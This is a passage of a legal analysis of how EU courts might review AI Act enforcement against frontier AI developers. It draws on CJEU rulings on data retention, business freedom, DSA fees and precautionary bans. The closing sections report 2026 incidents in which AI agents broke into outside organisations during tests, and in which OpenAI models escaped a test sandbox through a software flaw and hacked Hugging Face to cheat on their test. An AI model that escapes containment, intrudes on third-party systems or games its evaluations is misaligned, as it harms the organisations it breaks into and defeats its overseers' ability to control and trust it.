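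- It let companies consider costs when deciding how well to protect the data, and did not ensure that they irreversibly destroyed the data afterwards or stored it in the EU.

The Court did not say whether any one of these defects would have been enough to invalidate the directive. The case note *Privacy is more than just a seven letter word* points out that the Court also did not limit the effects of its ruling in time, so the directive was invalid from the day it entered into force.

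### Farmers and company owners

Four years earlier, the court had relied on the same rights to rule against a duty to publish. EU rules required national authorities to list every farm subsidy recipient's name, municipality and exact payment on a searchable website. A farmer and a farming partnership in the German state of Hesse sued to keep their details off it. They said the subsidies made up 30% to 70% of recipients' income, so strangers could estimate what recipients earned.

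In *Volker und Markus Schecke and Eifert* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that taxpayers have a right to know how governments spend public money. But it found no sign that the Council and the Commission had considered milder options, such as naming only people who received large or frequent payments, so it struck down the publication rules as they applied to natural persons. The institutions lost because they could not show that they had looked for milder rules, whereas Amazon lost its case even though it had proposed several. A legislature that wants to publish personal data should therefore examine the alternatives before it adopts the law and record its reasons.

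Companies did much worse. The Court held that a company can object to publication of its name under Articles 7 and 8 only if the name identifies a person, as the partnership's did. Even then, publication was proportionate, because companies already have heavier duties to publish information about themselves and checking whether each name identified a person would overburden the authorities. This is consistent with Amazon's partial success in getting a stricter test for its confidential information, since a company's name is hardly a trade secret. But *Schecke* would do little to help a frontier developer challenge a duty to publish its own name and the amount of compute it used.

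The court took a similar approach to registers of *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control companies. A 2015 EU directive gave access to authorities, banks and anyone else who could show a legitimate interest. A 2018 amendment opened the registers to everyone, to make it harder to hide criminal money behind companies. The public could see at least an owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and stake in the company.

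*CJEU: WM and Sovim SA v. Luxembourg Business Registers* (Zigo, 2023) describes two challenges from Luxembourg. A property company wanted to hide the details of its owner, known as WM, because he often travelled to unstable countries where he might be kidnapped. Another company, Sovim, objected in principle to public access. The Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, considered the interference only moderate because the data were limited and not especially sensitive.

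In *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that public access to data on companies' owners was invalid. Its press release, *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), explains that an unlimited number of people could learn about an owner's finances, and that anyone could copy and spread the data. The court accepted that preventing money laundering could justify even a serious interference. But it found that the earlier rule, which required a "legitimate interest" for access, was much less intrusive, and that the extra benefits of public access did not make up for the difference. The court rejected the Commission's argument that the difficulty of defining "legitimate interest" justified giving everyone access. Member states could require users to register and could exempt owners in exceptional circumstances, but the court found these optional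 safeguards too weak.

The court also held that transparency alone could not justify the interference, because that principle mainly concerns public institutions. An AI law that exposed personal data would therefore need a more specific purpose, such as preventing accidents. Zigo reports that campaigners criticised the judgment because journalists and civil society groups use open registers to investigate corruption. The legislature responded in 2024 by bringing back the legitimate-interest test, but the dispute continues. Chambers' *Act II before the CJEU* (2026), by lawyers who acted in the case, reports that a Luxembourg court sent the CJEU new questions in May 2026 about when owners can restrict access.

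### What makes review strict

All three laws exposed information about identifiable people. The Court protected even information about work and business, such as farm income and company shares. A law that made developers publish the names of the engineers responsible for an accident would therefore interfere with those engineers' rights.

The number of people affected matters but is not decisive. The Data Retention Directive covered almost everyone, while the other laws the Court struck down covered only farmers or company owners. The owners' registers were so intrusive because an unlimited number of people could look at them. The risk of abuse made safeguards important, and the Court required them in the law itself rather than leaving member states to choose whether to add them.

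A law can survive strict review, but the legislature has to show more than a good aim and a plausible benefit. For personal data, it must also show that the law collects and reveals no more than it needs to.

### When only a company's freedom is at stake

The freedom to conduct a business gets much weaker protection. Sky had paid millions for exclusive rights to show Europa League football in Austria. An EU directive required Sky to let other broadcasters use short extracts in their news programmes and allowed it to charge them only for the extra cost of providing access. Courthouse News reports that Sky wanted €700 a minute from ORF, the public broadcaster.

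In *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a limit on what Sky could charge for news extracts from broadcasts to which it had bought exclusive rights. The Court found the limit proportionate even though Sky could not earn anything from the extracts, because the legislature was entitled to put the public's access to information above Sky's freedom of contract. If a legislature can deprive a company of that income so that viewers can see football highlights on the news, it can almost certainly make a frontier developer pay for safety tests.

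The main decision on the other side is *Alemo-Herron v Parkwood Leisure*, also from 2013. The London borough of Lewisham had employed leisure staff whose contracts entitled them to pay rises negotiated by a local-government bargaining body. Their jobs later moved to Parkwood, a private company that could not take part in those negotiations. The staff claimed rises agreed after the transfer. They relied on UK law, which gave them more protection than an EU directive on business transfers required.

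Parkwood won. As the Institute of Employment Rights' *ECJ unexpectedly finds in favour of employer in Alemo-Herron vs. Parkwood Leisure* reports, the Court of Justice thought binding the company in this way could harm "the very essence of its freedom to conduct a business". The court left the directive in force but interpreted it in light of Article 16, so that member states could not bind a new employer to later agreements it had no chance to negotiate.

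Many academics dislike the decision. *Minimum Harmonisation after Alemo-Herron* examines who benefits when judges use fundamental rights to limit national laws that go beyond an EU minimum. Giubboni, in *Freedom to conduct a business and EU labour law*, criticises what he calls a neoliberal reading of Article 16 that gives employers a right against supposedly excessive worker protection. Gill-Pedro, in *Freedom to Conduct Business in EU Law*, argues that the court has moved towards understanding freedom as non-interference, so that any restriction makes a company less free. He thinks the text of Article 16 and older cases better fit freedom as non-domination, which treats arbitrary power as the main threat to freedom.

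The disagreement matters for AI because, if Article 16 protects companies mainly against arbitrary power, a clear duty to test a model hardly interferes with it, but an official's open-ended power over a company's decisions does. *AGET Iraklis* (2016), where the Court of Justice objected to a Greek law that let officials block mass redundancies on vague grounds, offers some support for this reading. The case also involved the freedom to set up a business in another member state, so the ruling did not rest on Article 16 alone.

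The best defence of *Alemo-Herron* is that Parkwood had no say over a central part of its costs. A frontier developer could make the same argument against a law that required it to follow every future standard written by a private body that excluded it. The developer would struggle to use the argument against Article 55 of the AI Act, because a public legislature wrote the duties and developers do not have to sign the code of practice. The court also weakened the precedent in *Asklepios Kliniken* (2017), when it accepted that later pay agreements could bind a new employer if national law let the employer adjust the terms.

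### A duty to scan and keep every conversation

A law that looks like an ordinary safety duty on frontier developers could still seriously interfere with other people's rights. Suppose an EU law required every frontier developer to scan all conversations with its chatbots for attempts to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, keep every conversation for two years, and give the authorities access on request. Article 55 does not impose such a duty, but a legislature might want one after an attack.

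The law would probably be invalid. It would be more intrusive than the Data Retention Directive because it would cover what people wrote, and people discuss their health, relationships and work with chatbots. It would also affect a large part of the population and treat every user as a possible weapon-builder, even though there would be no evidence against nearly all of them.

A law that let officials freely search users' conversations with an AI might fail before the judges reached proportionality, even if the conversations stayed on the developer's servers. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. A law that gave officials only a few conversations, under strict conditions, would have a better chance.

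The Commission would have two serious arguments. The first is that a biological attack could kill far more people than most crimes the police investigate with telephone records. This would carry weight, but *Digital Rights Ireland* shows that even a vital aim does not make every useful measure necessary. The second is that developers already process the conversations and may already scan them for misuse. But telephone companies also already processed the records they had to keep, and the Court still struck down the directive. Users could reply that a company's own short-term checks are very different from a legal duty to build an archive for the state.

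Users would have a weaker case arguing that scanning is pointless because a terrorist could run an open-weight model on a private computer. The Court rejected a similar argument about anonymous communication. A gap in coverage makes a measure less effective, but not unsuitable.

Developers could also object. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), the Court of Justice ruled out a court order that would have made an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music. The filter would have been complicated, costly and permanent, and installed at the provider's expense. The Court found that the order would seriously interfere with the provider's freedom to conduct a business and would also affect its customers' rights. Article 16 of the Charter, which protects the freedom to conduct a business, is much more useful to a company when the measure it challenges also interferes with its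 customers' rights.

A legislature that wanted the law to survive should start by narrowing its targets. *No General Obligation for Data Retention* (Jurius, 2017) reports that the Court allows targeted retention of traffic and location data to fight serious crime, if limited to what is strictly necessary. For chatbots, the law could require developers to scan only for a short list of weapons-related activities, and only in services that could give substantial help with them. Developers would delete everything the filter did not flag. They would still need a person to check what it did flag, because a filter that wrongly flagged one innocent conversation in a thousand would flag 10,000 in every 10 million.

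Limiting which conversations developers keep would not fully solve the problem, because the filter would still scan innocent people's conversations. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court allowed automated analysis of all users' traffic and location data only during a genuine, serious threat to national security that was present or foreseeable. That judgment did not concern content. Permanently scanning every conversation would go further than the analysis it allowed, and would remain vulnerable even if developers deleted nearly all the conversations immediately. Limiting the scan to accounts with access to specialised biology tools, for example, would be much easier to defend.

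Both the scanning and the storage should have time limits. The duty to scan could expire unless the legislature or an independent body found that the threat continued. Developers could keep a flagged conversation for a few weeks, and longer only if investigators showed they needed it. Storing everything for two years would repeat one of the directive's mistakes.

The law would also need to require a **court or independent authority** to approve each request for stored conversations. In *G.D. v Commissioner of An Garda Síochána*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) held that a police officer could not approve police requests, because whoever authorises access must be independent of those who ask for it. The AI Office should therefore not approve its own requests. The law could allow faster access in an emergency if an independent review followed shortly afterwards.

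With all of these safeguards, a duty to scan high-risk services and briefly keep flagged conversations might well survive, but a duty to keep everything probably would not, however carefully the law controlled access. Users could also get such a law before the Court of Justice more easily than developers could. Any user could ask a national court to stop a developer from storing their conversations, and that court could then ask the Court of Justice whether the law was valid.

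## The annulled Meta and TikTok fees, and rules set in the wrong legal form

A company can also defeat an EU decision by showing that the Commission put a rule in the wrong kind of legal act, without having to show that the decision breached anyone's rights. Meta and TikTok won on this ground on 10 September 2025, when the General Court annulled the supervisory fees the Commission had charged them for 2023 under the Digital Services Act.

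EU law has a hierarchy of acts. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must settle the essential elements of a subject in the law itself. A delegated act can deal with the rest. The Commission can use an *implementing act* only to apply the law uniformly, not to add to it. Guidelines rank below all of these.

### A counting method in an annex

The DSA makes very large platforms pay for their own supervision. Each platform's fee must be proportionate to its "average monthly active recipients", roughly its monthly users. The Commission sets the individual fees by implementing act, but Article 43 of the DSA requires it to set out the "detailed methodology" for calculating them in a delegated act.

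The Commission adopted that delegated act in March 2023. Its formula depended on the number of users, but the act only listed three sources for finding that number: figures reported by the platforms, information that authorities request, and anything else available to the Commission. When the Commission set the first fees that November, it found that platforms had counted their users differently and that some wanted to keep their figures or methods confidential. It therefore took data from two analytics companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, processed them by a common method, and attached that method to every fee decision as an annex.

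In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union approved much of this. The fees divide up the Commission's costs, so what matters is how many users a platform has compared with the others, and a common counting method treats platforms more equally than letting each use its own. The Commission could also use outside data, but it could not put the method in an annex to implementing acts. The court called the counting method an "essential and indispensable element" of the fee, because nobody can calculate a proportionate fee without it, so the duty to set out a detailed method by delegated act covered counting too. Using an annex avoided two checks on delegated acts. The Commission must consult experts from every member state before adopting one, and Parliament and the Council may object before it enters into force.

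The court meant only that counting is an essential part of the fee method, so a delegated act would have been enough to settle it. If counting were an essential element of the law itself, not even a delegated act could have done so.

The Commission argued that the annex merely explained its reasoning. The court disagreed, because the annex was a long, general document intended for all providers. It also rejected the argument that a detailed delegated act would need constant updating, since delegated acts are the DSA's means of keeping up with market and technical change. The Commission could not rely on confidentiality either, because the annex contained no confidential data.

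### The companies still had to pay

The court temporarily kept the annulled decisions in force. It had found nothing wrong with the obligation to pay a fee, and immediate refunds could have left the Commission without money to supervise platforms. The Commission has to replace the decisions within a reasonable period of at most 12 months, which under the judgment starts only when the ruling becomes final. Garot (2026), in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, instead counts the 12 months from the date of the judgment, and a Commission spokesperson quoted by Insurance Journal (2025) also said the Commission "now" had 12 months.

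That has made a large difference, because the Commission appealed in both cases. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment* dates the Meta appeal to 20 November 2025. The 12 months will not start while the appeals are pending. If the Commission loses, it can either adopt a new delegated act or, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, add the counting method to the 2023 act.

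The European Commission is still charging the fees. According to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), platforms paid all of the €54.8 million charged in 2025 on time. By the end of March 2026, eleven fee cases were before the EU courts, including the two appeals, and Google, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat had also sued.

Meta's main complaint also remains unresolved. It told Insurance Journal that loss-making companies do not have to pay, however many users they have, so others pay more than their share. The General Court did not rule on TikTok's other arguments either, because the counting method's wrong legal form was enough to annul the decision.

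### Zalando and the unclear counting rule

A week before the fee judgments, the same court rejected a complaint from Zalando about the same missing method. Zalando sells its own clothes and also lets other sellers use its website, and only the second activity makes it an online platform. The Commission counted all of Zalando's monthly users, more than 83 million. Zalando claimed about 30 million, an estimate based on the partner sellers' share of sales.

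The court sided with the Commission. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025), Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen partners' information. Some products had a single page for all sellers, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. The Commission could therefore treat every visitor as exposed to partners' information.

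Zalando also argued that the DSA breached legal certainty because nobody knew exactly how to count users. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) summarises the court's answer that rules need not remove all doubt. The DSA lets each platform choose a reliable method that suits its service, as long as it does not underestimate its users. Neither the Commission's failure to adopt a delegated act on counting nor the more detailed counting rules in the Digital Markets Act made the DSA's rule unlawful. Garot adds that the court accepted minimum visit lengths of 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. The court did not object to overestimates, because designation depends only on whether a platform passes 45 million users.

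That reasoning works well for a platform with 83 million users but badly for one with 44 million. In *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, Brandstätter (2026) points out that the counting method could decide whether smaller and hybrid services come under the Commission's supervision. Zalando, which has appealed, complained to Euronews (2025) that the lack of a common method leads to "incoherent, uneven application of the law".

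The rulings are compatible because they address different complaints. Under the DSA, the Commission "may" adopt a delegated act on how to count users for designation, so it could leave the rule open. For fees, the DSA required a detailed method by delegated act, but the Commission set the method in another form. Garot argues that the fee judgments have in effect turned "may" into "shall", because the court insisted that the number of users must mean the same thing throughout the DSA. That prediction is plausible, but the court did not need to go that far to annul a fee. The safer lesson for the AI Act is that the Commission may leave a rule vague but cannot then fill the gap with a general rule in a form the law does not allow.

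### Why a fine is harder to repair than a fee

Meta and TikTok would have owed a fee under any counting method, which made it reasonable to keep the decisions in force. A developer owes no fine unless the Commission proves an infringement, so a court would have little reason to preserve a fine that depends on an unlawful rule.

The Commission would also struggle to repair the fine afterwards. It can recalculate an old fee under a new delegated act, but EU law does not allow retroactive penalties. A delegated act adopted in 2027 could not make a developer's lawful conduct in 2026 an infringement, so the cures below would mostly protect future fines.

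### The compute threshold and how to count towards it

The 10^25 FLOP presumption is in the AI Act itself, so a developer whose model is clearly above the threshold could not get a fine annulled on the ground that the threshold was set in the wrong legal form. The Commission can change the number only by delegated act, so it could not use guidelines to lower it to 5 × 10^24, and a court would almost certainly annul a fine based on such a change.

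A developer would probably fail if it argued that the threshold is an essential element of the law, which only Parliament and the Council can change. The legislature made the basic choice when it decided to regulate models with high-impact capabilities, and the threshold only creates a presumption about which models have them. The Commission must still use the right power. In *Parliament v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a delegated regulation because the Commission had amended a law when it was only allowed to supplement it.

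The method for counting computation is more open to challenge. The Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and the Commission put much of the detail in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for training runs and another 2 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data. Together these come to 1.1 × 10^25, so the model passes the 10^25 threshold only if the computation used to generate the data counts. The Commission would probably win that dispute, because the Act's preamble mentions synthetic data generation. It would have more trouble if a model passed the threshold only because of a detail that was in the guidelines but not in the Act.

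Such a fine would resemble the annulled fees, but the precedent is imperfect. Article 53 of the AI Act allows the Commission to set methods for measuring compute by delegated act, whereas the DSA *required* a delegated act for the fee method. *Zalando* also supports letting developers choose a reliable method. The Commission could remove most of the doubt by moving its counting rules into a delegated act. It should base that act on Article 51 as well, because the power in Article 53 concerns developers' technical documentation, not the classification of their models.

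### Designation under Annex XIII

When the Commission designates a model below the threshold, it applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training data, the results of capability tests and the number of users. A model counts as having a high impact on the market through its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

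The legislature set these criteria and authorised the Commission to apply them to individual models, so a designation that discusses one model's characteristics is in the right form. The risk would arise if the Commission invented a scoring formula, with a weight for each criterion, and attached it to every designation, because that would again put a general rule in an annex. The Commission could avoid this by giving reasons specific to each model or by putting the formula in a delegated act, which the Act allows it to use to specify and update the criteria.

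A developer that objects to its designation should challenge it promptly rather than wait for a fine. The plea of illegality works against general rules, but not against an individual decision that the developer could have challenged at the time. If the developer misses the deadline, it will probably have to accept the designation in any later case.

### The code of practice

Developers may rely on the code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55, but signing it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. The Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

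Signing the code still matters in practice. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code, and Article 101 requires it to take their commitments into account when setting fines. The July 2025 guidelines suggest that a developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, compare its own measures with the code. Under the guidelines, such a developer may also receive more requests for information.

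Refusing to sign the code is not an infringement. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching Article 55, but not for breaching the code. If it fined Meta only because Meta had skipped a test that the code recommends, the fine would be very vulnerable in court, since the Commission would be treating a voluntary document as binding on a company that rejected it. A fine on a signatory would be somewhat easier to defend, because the signatory had named the code as its means of compliance, but it could still argue that it met the legal duty in another way.

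If a developer argues that the law was too uncertain for it to know what "state of the art" testing meant, the Commission will naturally point to the code. But the more it relies on the code, the more the code looks like a binding rule in the wrong legal form. The Commission can reasonably use the code as evidence of what a careful developer would have known, as long as it proves the breach of Article 55 separately. *Zalando* helps the Commission because it expects a company facing a flexible rule to choose a reliable way to comply. That help is limited because Zalando was contesting a designation, and courts expect more clarity from a rule when breaking it carries a penalty.

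The simplest fix is for the Commission to tell a developer which test is missing, and why the developer's own test is inadequate, before fining it for refusing to act. To set expectations for all developers at once, the Commission could rely on harmonised standards. As adopted in 2024, the Act also let it approve a code by implementing act and give the code "general validity" in the EU. That would provide a firmer legal basis than a voluntary code, but an implementing act still could not add duties that Article 55 does not contain.

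### The guidelines and the company that modifies a model

The July 2025 guidelines also use numbers to answer two questions that the Act answers only in words. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. They treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

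Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a software company retrains it for legal work. If the retraining uses more than a third of the original compute, or 10^25 FLOP, the company becomes a provider and takes on the full duties for models with systemic risk. Few companies would reach that threshold by accident, because 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $14 million.

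Now suppose the company uses only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but the developer has kept its training compute secret and the company cannot estimate it. The guidelines then substitute the 10^25 threshold for the missing figure. A third of that is about 3.3 × 10^24, which the company has exceeded, so it becomes a provider. The same work on the same model would not have made it a provider if it had known the developer's actual figure.

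| Compute used for the modification | Original compute known (3 × 10^25) | Original compute unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Not a provider | Provider |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP | Not a provider | Provider |
| 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Provider | Provider |

A fine on that company based only on the one-third threshold would be the most vulnerable in court. The fraction does not appear in the Act, and none of the delegated powers in the Act as adopted clearly covers it. The Commission could still win by proving that the company had in substance developed a new model, for example because the retraining added dangerous capabilities that the original lacked. To make the fraction itself binding, the Commission would probably need Parliament and the Council to write it into the Act or to give the Commission a new delegated power.

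A fine based only on the guidelines' figure of 10^23 FLOP would be open to challenge for the same reason. The Act's preamble instead treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general enough. The two tests can conflict. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so training a billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is well below the guidelines' figure, even though the model may meet the preamble's test.

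### "Guidelines bind only the Commission"

The Commission's best reply is that its guidelines impose no obligations on anyone. In them, the Commission explains how it reads the Act and describes its figures as indicative, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines do limit the Commission itself, however. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its published guidelines in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment.

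This reply is strong when the guidelines help a company. The developer of the billion-parameter model could cite the 10^23 figure to contest a fine, and the Commission would struggle to explain why the developer should not have relied on it. The guidelines also make the law more predictable, and it would be perverse if the Commission were legally safer when it gave companies no guidance.

The reply is much weaker when the Commission uses a figure against a company. Calling the annex an explanation did not save it in the General Court's fee judgment, because the court looked at the annex's content and intended use. If the Commission decides that a company is a provider because it exceeded one third, it is using the guidelines as a rule. The Commission could fairly answer that it has not evaded a delegated act, because the AI Act never required one on modifiers. That would show that *TikTok*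 is an imperfect precedent, but the Commission would still have to justify the fine from the Act itself.

### The 2026 changes

The Digital Omnibus left the guidelines and the code non-binding and kept the 10^25 presumption in Article 51. Its most important change here is to enforcement. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the Omnibus gave the Commission exclusive supervision of AI *systems* that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems built into very large platforms and search engines. A frontier developer's own chatbot would normally fall into the first group. New Articles 75a to 75d add inspections, binding commitments, fines and rights of defence.

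On 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft procedural rules for these cases, which it planned to adopt by the end of the year. The draft covers access to the evidence, business secrets and time limits for fines, so it fixes none of the weaknesses above. It applies to cases about AI systems, and Article 101 provides for separate procedural rules on fines for developers of general-purpose models.

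The draft also raises a question of legal form. Rijo reports that the Commission would have five years to impose a fine and that any of six investigative steps would restart the clock, with a maximum of ten years. These limits would appear in an implementing act, whereas the DSA and the Digital Markets Act set theirs in the law itself. In *ACF Chemiefarma* (1970), the Court of Justice said that fixing limitation periods is a matter for the legislature. A company fined in the seventh year of an investigation could cite that case to challenge the fine.

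The Commission would answer that the legislature told it to set the time limits this way, which puts it in a stronger position than in *TikTok*, where it had no authority for the annex. The company would then have to make the harder argument that the Omnibus itself delegated a decision that Parliament and the Council had to make. The Commission could avoid this dispute by imposing fines within the original five years or by asking the legislature to put the time limits in the Act.

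## EU bans under scientific uncertainty, and the power to withdraw a model

The Commission's harshest power over a frontier developer is to take its model off the EU market. A "request" under Article 93 of the AI Act to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is in effect an order, because the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. A restriction could be as narrow as switching off one feature for European customers. A withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also takes the model away from customers who already use it. A developer can recall a model quickly if it runs the model on its own servers, but nobody can recall the weights (the model's parameters) once people have downloaded them.

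Article 93 specifies little about the evidence the Commission needs. The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but for a withdrawal the article requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would be unlikely to accept weaker evidence for a withdrawal than for a milder measure. It would probably look to the *precautionary principle*, which lets authorities act against a serious risk before scientists have proved that it exists. The principle began in EU environmental policy, and in *Artegodan* (2002) the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) treated it as a general principle that also covers public health and safety. The main cases concern chemicals and animal feed, so the Commission would first have to persuade a court that the principle extends to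 a model that hacks computers.

### How much evidence is enough

Farmers used to add small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to speed up growth. Pfizer was the only producer of one of these, virginiamycin. Denmark banned it in January 1998, fearing that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make related human medicines useless. The Commission asked its scientific committee on animal nutrition for an opinion. According to the article *Precautionary principle*, the committee found no "immediate risk to public health in Denmark" and thought the Danish data did not justify a ban. The Council nevertheless banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics throughout the EU that December.

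In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld the ban. According to the UN Environment Programme, Pfizer alleged errors in the risk assessment, misuse of the precautionary principle, inadequate reasons and a breach of its legitimate expectations, and lost on every point. The court held that authorities need not wait for conclusive proof of a risk, but they cannot act on mere conjecture, and the scientific data available at the time must adequately support the risk. Authorities also cannot insist on zero risk, because nobody can prove that a product is perfectly safe. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), scientists assess the risk, and political institutions then decide how much of it the public should bear.

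The Court of Justice went slightly further in *Afton Chemical* (2010). A 2009 directive limited MMT, a fuel additive containing manganese, to 6 milligrams of manganese per litre from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. Afton, which made MMT, told a British court that the lower limit amounted to a ban and that the science did not support it. The studies were inconclusive, but the Court of Justice held that the legislature could still act if the risk, should it materialise, was likely to cause real harm to health. So a company gains little by pointing out that the studies are incomplete if the possible harm is grave.

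The Commission would struggle to justify withdrawing a particular model if it had only a theoretical argument that very capable AI models may escape human control, because a court would probably treat that as conjecture. Careful tests showing that the model gave novices reliable help in making a dangerous pathogen should be enough to establish a risk and justify withdrawal, even if nobody had yet tried to use the model that way.

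### Who must produce the evidence

In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides, after the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found that they endangered honeybees. Their manufacturers, Bayer and Syngenta, held EU approvals that had not expired. The General Court dismissed their challenges in 2018. It said that a manufacturer must prove a pesticide is safe to get approval, but the Commission must justify withdrawing that approval early. The precautionary principle lightens the Commission's burden, so solid evidence that raises reasonable doubts about safety is enough.

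The Commission could also rely on evidence about one use of a product to restrict another. EFSA had assessed treated seeds and granules but not sprays. The Commission restricted sprays too, because the insecticide spreads through the plant's tissues in each case. The Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2021). An AI Office that had tested a model as a chatbot might use similar reasoning to restrict the same model as an *agent*, a system that carries out tasks on its own, but it would need an equally good explanation of why the agent poses the same danger.

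A frontier developer needs no EU approval to release a model, so the Commission bears the burden of proof from the start. But developers hold most of the evidence. To get it, the Commission can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can also evaluate the model under Article 92 if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts.

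The Commission's capacity to do this is limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter objecting that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations and urging the EU to build the capacity to check them.

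The evidence must also be current. *Greenham and Abel*, a 2004 case about a French authorisation scheme for fortified foods, required a detailed assessment based on the most reliable data and the latest international research. This is a demanding condition for AI, because a model evaluation done in the spring may reveal little about the version customers use in the autumn, after the developer has retrained it and added safeguards.

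### What procedure the Commission owes

In *Pfizer*, the institutions could reject their own experts' conclusion, but they had to give reasons at least as scientifically sound as the opinion they rejected. They met this standard by relying on parts of that opinion and on reports from other national and international bodies. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a parallel case in the Court of First Instance, they had banned another antibiotic without getting a scientific opinion on it. The court upheld that ban too, but said that such a step is exceptional and requires other guarantees of scientific objectivity. The Commission would therefore be unwise to withdraw a model without consulting the Scientific Panel.

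The Commission must weigh costs as well. In August 2013 it restricted another insecticide, fipronil, after EFSA found a high risk to bees from treated maize seed. BASF sued, and in *BASF Agro v Commission* (2018) the General Court largely annulled the restrictions, on the same day that it upheld those on neonicotinoids. In a policy paper from 2000, the Commission had undertaken to examine the costs and benefits of acting, and of not acting, whenever it relied on the precautionary principle. The decisive difference was that the Commission had at least considered a study of the economic effects for the neonicotinoids, but could not show that it had considered those effects for fipronil.

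This is consistent with *Amazon*, where the same court said that the legislature does not always need an impact assessment. The legislature in *Amazon* was making a general law, whereas the Commission was using a power that the legislature had given it, as it would be when ordering a model's withdrawal. The assessment need not be long or take a particular form, so the Commission could comply even in a hurry by writing a few pages on what would happen to the businesses that rely on the model if it were withdrawn, and what might happen if it stayed on the market.

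Article 94 of the AI Act also gives developers procedural rights taken from EU product law. The Commission must state the exact grounds for its order and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before adopting it. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the order.

### When the Commission must look again

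Later research does not make a ban unlawful retroactively, but the authority must reconsider the ban as knowledge improves. In *Afton*, the legislature's case was stronger because the directive provided for reviewing the manganese limit once a better test method existed. The Commission also promised to review the neonicotinoid restrictions within two years. That review did not help the manufacturers, because in 2018 the Commission extended the restrictions to all outdoor use.

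Reviewing a ban matters more for a model than for a pesticide, because a developer can change a model in weeks. An indefinite ban would be very hard to defend as necessary once the developer has fixed the model. A careful order would specify which test the model must pass to return to the market.

### The AI Office's first steps

The Commission has not yet come close to such an order. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal questions. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*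 that the questions covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. She did not name the recipients. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

The AI Office then turned to two sets of incidents from the summer, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. By mid-October the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain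 under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

Uuk reports that the Commission followed up in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Officially, the Commission said only that it was still assessing the two companies' replies.

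### Could the Commission withdraw the model that hacked Hugging Face?

OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had escaped from a secure test environment. As Stan describes it, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test they were taking.

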